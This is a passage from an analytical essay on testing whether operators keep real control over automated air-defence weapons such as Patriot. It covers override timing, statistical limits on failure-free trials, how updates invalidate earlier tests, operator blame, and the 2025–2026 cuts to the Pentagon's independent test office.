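A crew that always pressed the button would score 90 percent if accuracy were the only measure. The third crew stops the most wrong engagements but also lets 60 attackers through.

Time to override should be measured from when evidence of the error appears on the screen until the launcher confirms that it will not fire. An average can hide overrides that come too late. Suppose the limit is 15 seconds, nine overrides take 6 seconds each, and the tenth takes 40. The average is 9.4 seconds, well within the limit, even though the tenth aircraft was shot down.

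Testers should also ask operators why they approved a shot. A good answer cites specific evidence, such as "It was faster than any airliner, off the route, and our IFF was working a minute ago," rather than just "It was red." Because people can invent good reasons afterwards, testers should compare each answer with the console's record of what the operator opened. They should ask about correct approvals too, since an operator who approved 180 real missiles without looking at any evidence was right every time without exercising judgment.

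### How much a clean result proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$, which makes it easy to check a claim in one's head.

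| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a wrong engagement, the true rate of wrong engagements could still be as high as about 1 percent. One wrong engagement in the 300 would raise that upper limit to about 1.6 percent. Testers who correct the cause of a failure cannot drop that trial and count the other 299, because those trials were run on the uncorrected system.

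The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with crews. If 20 crews each complete 15 trials, there are 300 trials, but a crew that misunderstands the IFF display will probably misunderstand it every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per crew and $\rho$ measures how alike one crew's results are. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the divisor is 3.8, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 79 independent ones and the limit rises to 3.7 percent. If each crew gets the same result every time, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 20, and the limit is 14 percent.

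Surprises make the problem worse, because a particular event can surprise each crew only once. A test of how 20 crews react to a silent IFF failure therefore yields only 20 results. Even if all 20 crews do well, the failure rate across all crews might still be as high as one in seven.

Small tests are much better at exposing a bad design. If six of the 20 crews shot at the friendly aircraft, testers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was at least 14 percent, and no sensible official would approve the weapon. Testers can cheaply estimate how often the identification software makes rare errors by running it alone on hundreds of thousands of recorded tracks. They have no equally cheap way to measure rare errors by people, so a crew error rate of one in 10,000 in a safety case is almost certainly based on an assumption.

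### Why updates and new threats void old results

A test result applies only to the software version, kind of threat and crew training that were tested. Suppose the old software wrongly labels 10 tracks in 10,000 as hostile, nearly all of them aircraft in steep descent. Crews have learned to doubt those labels and catch eight of the errors, leaving two wrong engagements. An update cuts the false labels to five, but the new errors involve slow aircraft near the coast. Crews keep checking steep descents and catch only one of the five, so wrong engagements double to four even though the software makes fewer errors.

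A new threat can do the same even if the programmers make no mistakes. If an enemy buys a cruise missile that flies as slowly as a light aircraft, engineers have to widen the software's criteria to include it, and some light aircraft will then meet the criteria too. The earlier 300 trials included neither the missile nor the new criteria, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate for either.

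Kahn and colleagues suggest that users may need to requalify after an upgrade, and they cite a Tesla recall in which drivers were given no training. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to make drivers more attentive to its driver-assistance system. It sent the correction as a software update with a text summary that drivers could ignore.

Retesting everything after every update would be impractical. If a rerun of the recorded tracks shows no change in the labels, a short check with a few crews may be enough. If the system now mislabels different tracks, crews need new training and then a test with errors they have not seen. This is much easier if testing starts early. Hawley complains that American programmes leave most testing until just before a formal approval, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything.

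### Evidence a reviewer should demand

Before approval, a reviewer should ask for the result of every trial, including abandoned ones, along with the software version and each crew's experience. A summary such as "operators performed satisfactorily" is of little use unless it also reports both kinds of error and the times of the slowest overrides. The reviewer also needs a list of the software's known mistakes and proof that crews have learned about them, which the Patriot crews of 2003 had not.

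A named person should be responsible for each important decision: accepting a known fault, certifying the crews, changing the recognition criteria, and suspending automatic fire if results get worse. Naming "the programme office" is not enough, because its staff will have changed by the time anyone reviews the decision.

Once a weapon is in service, its log is the best evidence of whether the crew's control is real. The log should record each label, the data behind it, what information the operator opened, and when the operator acted. Reviewers should sample ordinary approvals as well as accidents. If operators used to open the flight history for half of all doubtful tracks and now do so for one in 20, their checking has declined, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

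Near-miss reports can include information that a log cannot, such as an operator's account of nearly firing at an airliner. A unit may file few reports because it makes few errors or because it doesn't report them, so reviewers should compare its reports with its log. A busy unit has a reporting problem if its log shows 12 late overrides and it has reported none of them. The incident repository in the Senate committee's June draft would help only if units sent it honest reports.

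The reviewer should also decide in advance what will trigger a new test. Reasonable triggers are a software update that changes labels, a new type of threat, a move to a region with different air traffic, a marked change in how often crews override the system, and staff turnover. If two-thirds of a battalion's operators have arrived since the last test, that test did not cover most of the current operators.

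### Whether operators become scapegoats

Critics object that focusing on crews makes it easier to blame them. An operator who is "in control" under the rules is the obvious person to punish when the weapon kills the wrong people, even if the display was misleading and the operator had ten seconds to decide. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

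Kahn and colleagues describe an extreme civilian case of people trusting software too much. Britain's Post Office used a faulty accounting system that reported missing money. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of the people running local branches were stealing than that the software was wrong, and 736 branch operators were wrongly prosecuted.

Hawley makes a similar argument about Patriot. In both of the 2003 accidents, he writes, the crews did what they had been trained to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system. He also considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, training operators harder and holding them responsible would mean expecting them to make up for a design that people cannot supervise well.

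This is a good reason not to treat training as a substitute for design, but it does not relieve operators of all responsibility. An officer who has time to read the altitude and fails to do so has made a mistake that no engineer could prevent. Responsibility should fall on those who had the knowledge, time and authority to prevent the harm, who will often include people far from the console.

A good test makes that question easier to answer. If 15 of 20 trained crews fall for a planted error, it is predictable that a crew will fall for it in war, and investigators should look at the person who accepted the design. If 19 of the 20 catch it, investigators have more reason to ask what the crew that fell for it in war did differently, though that crew may only have been tired or unlucky. This works only if testers keep the results and investigators can see them.

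Punishment also affects what operators report. An operator who expects a reprimand for reporting a near miss will keep quiet, and the next crew will meet the same fault without warning. An armed force can protect operators who report honestly and still discipline recklessness or concealment.

### The Pentagon's independent test office in 2026

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the official best placed to insist on such tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and so does not depend on the people trying to get a weapon approved.

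In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered a drastic reduction of the Defense Department's test office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes his order as saying that the office did redundant and non-essential work and slowed weapons delivery. Former senior officials said the cut could speed up fielding but would remove critical independent oversight. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

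The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. The group that covers land warfare had 19 posts before the order, 4 just after it and 5 in January. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025, though some of those dropped had been cancelled or merged.

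Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The staff have an interest in the size of their office, but some of the damage is easy to verify. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic members of Congress point out that his order ended the office's contractor support. They also cite GAO's finding that staff then lacked access to central test data for about two months.

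The budget points the same way. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name for itself, lists the account that funds the office:

| Fiscal year | Operational test and evaluation |
|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $348.7 million |
| 2026, enacted | $336.1 million |
| 2027, requested | $112.4 million |

The authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the director to carry out his legal duties. According to the letter, the department is not doing so. Congress does not have to accept the request. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft, so the final amount was not yet law.

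According to the letter, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. Without them, an outside reviewer can no longer easily check whether a weapon's known faults were corrected from one year to the next. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money.

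The effect may be greatest for new weapons that the Pentagon buys through its faster procedures. The letter cites GAO figures from February 2026 showing that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes under one such procedure. It also cites a concern that the services might be using the faster procedures to avoid operational testing.

A small staff can still approve a test plan and read a report, but it will find it harder to notice that the crews were hand-picked or that 300 trials came from only 20 crews. A reviewer should therefore ask early whether the weapon is on the office's oversight list and, if not, who outside the programme has seen the raw results.
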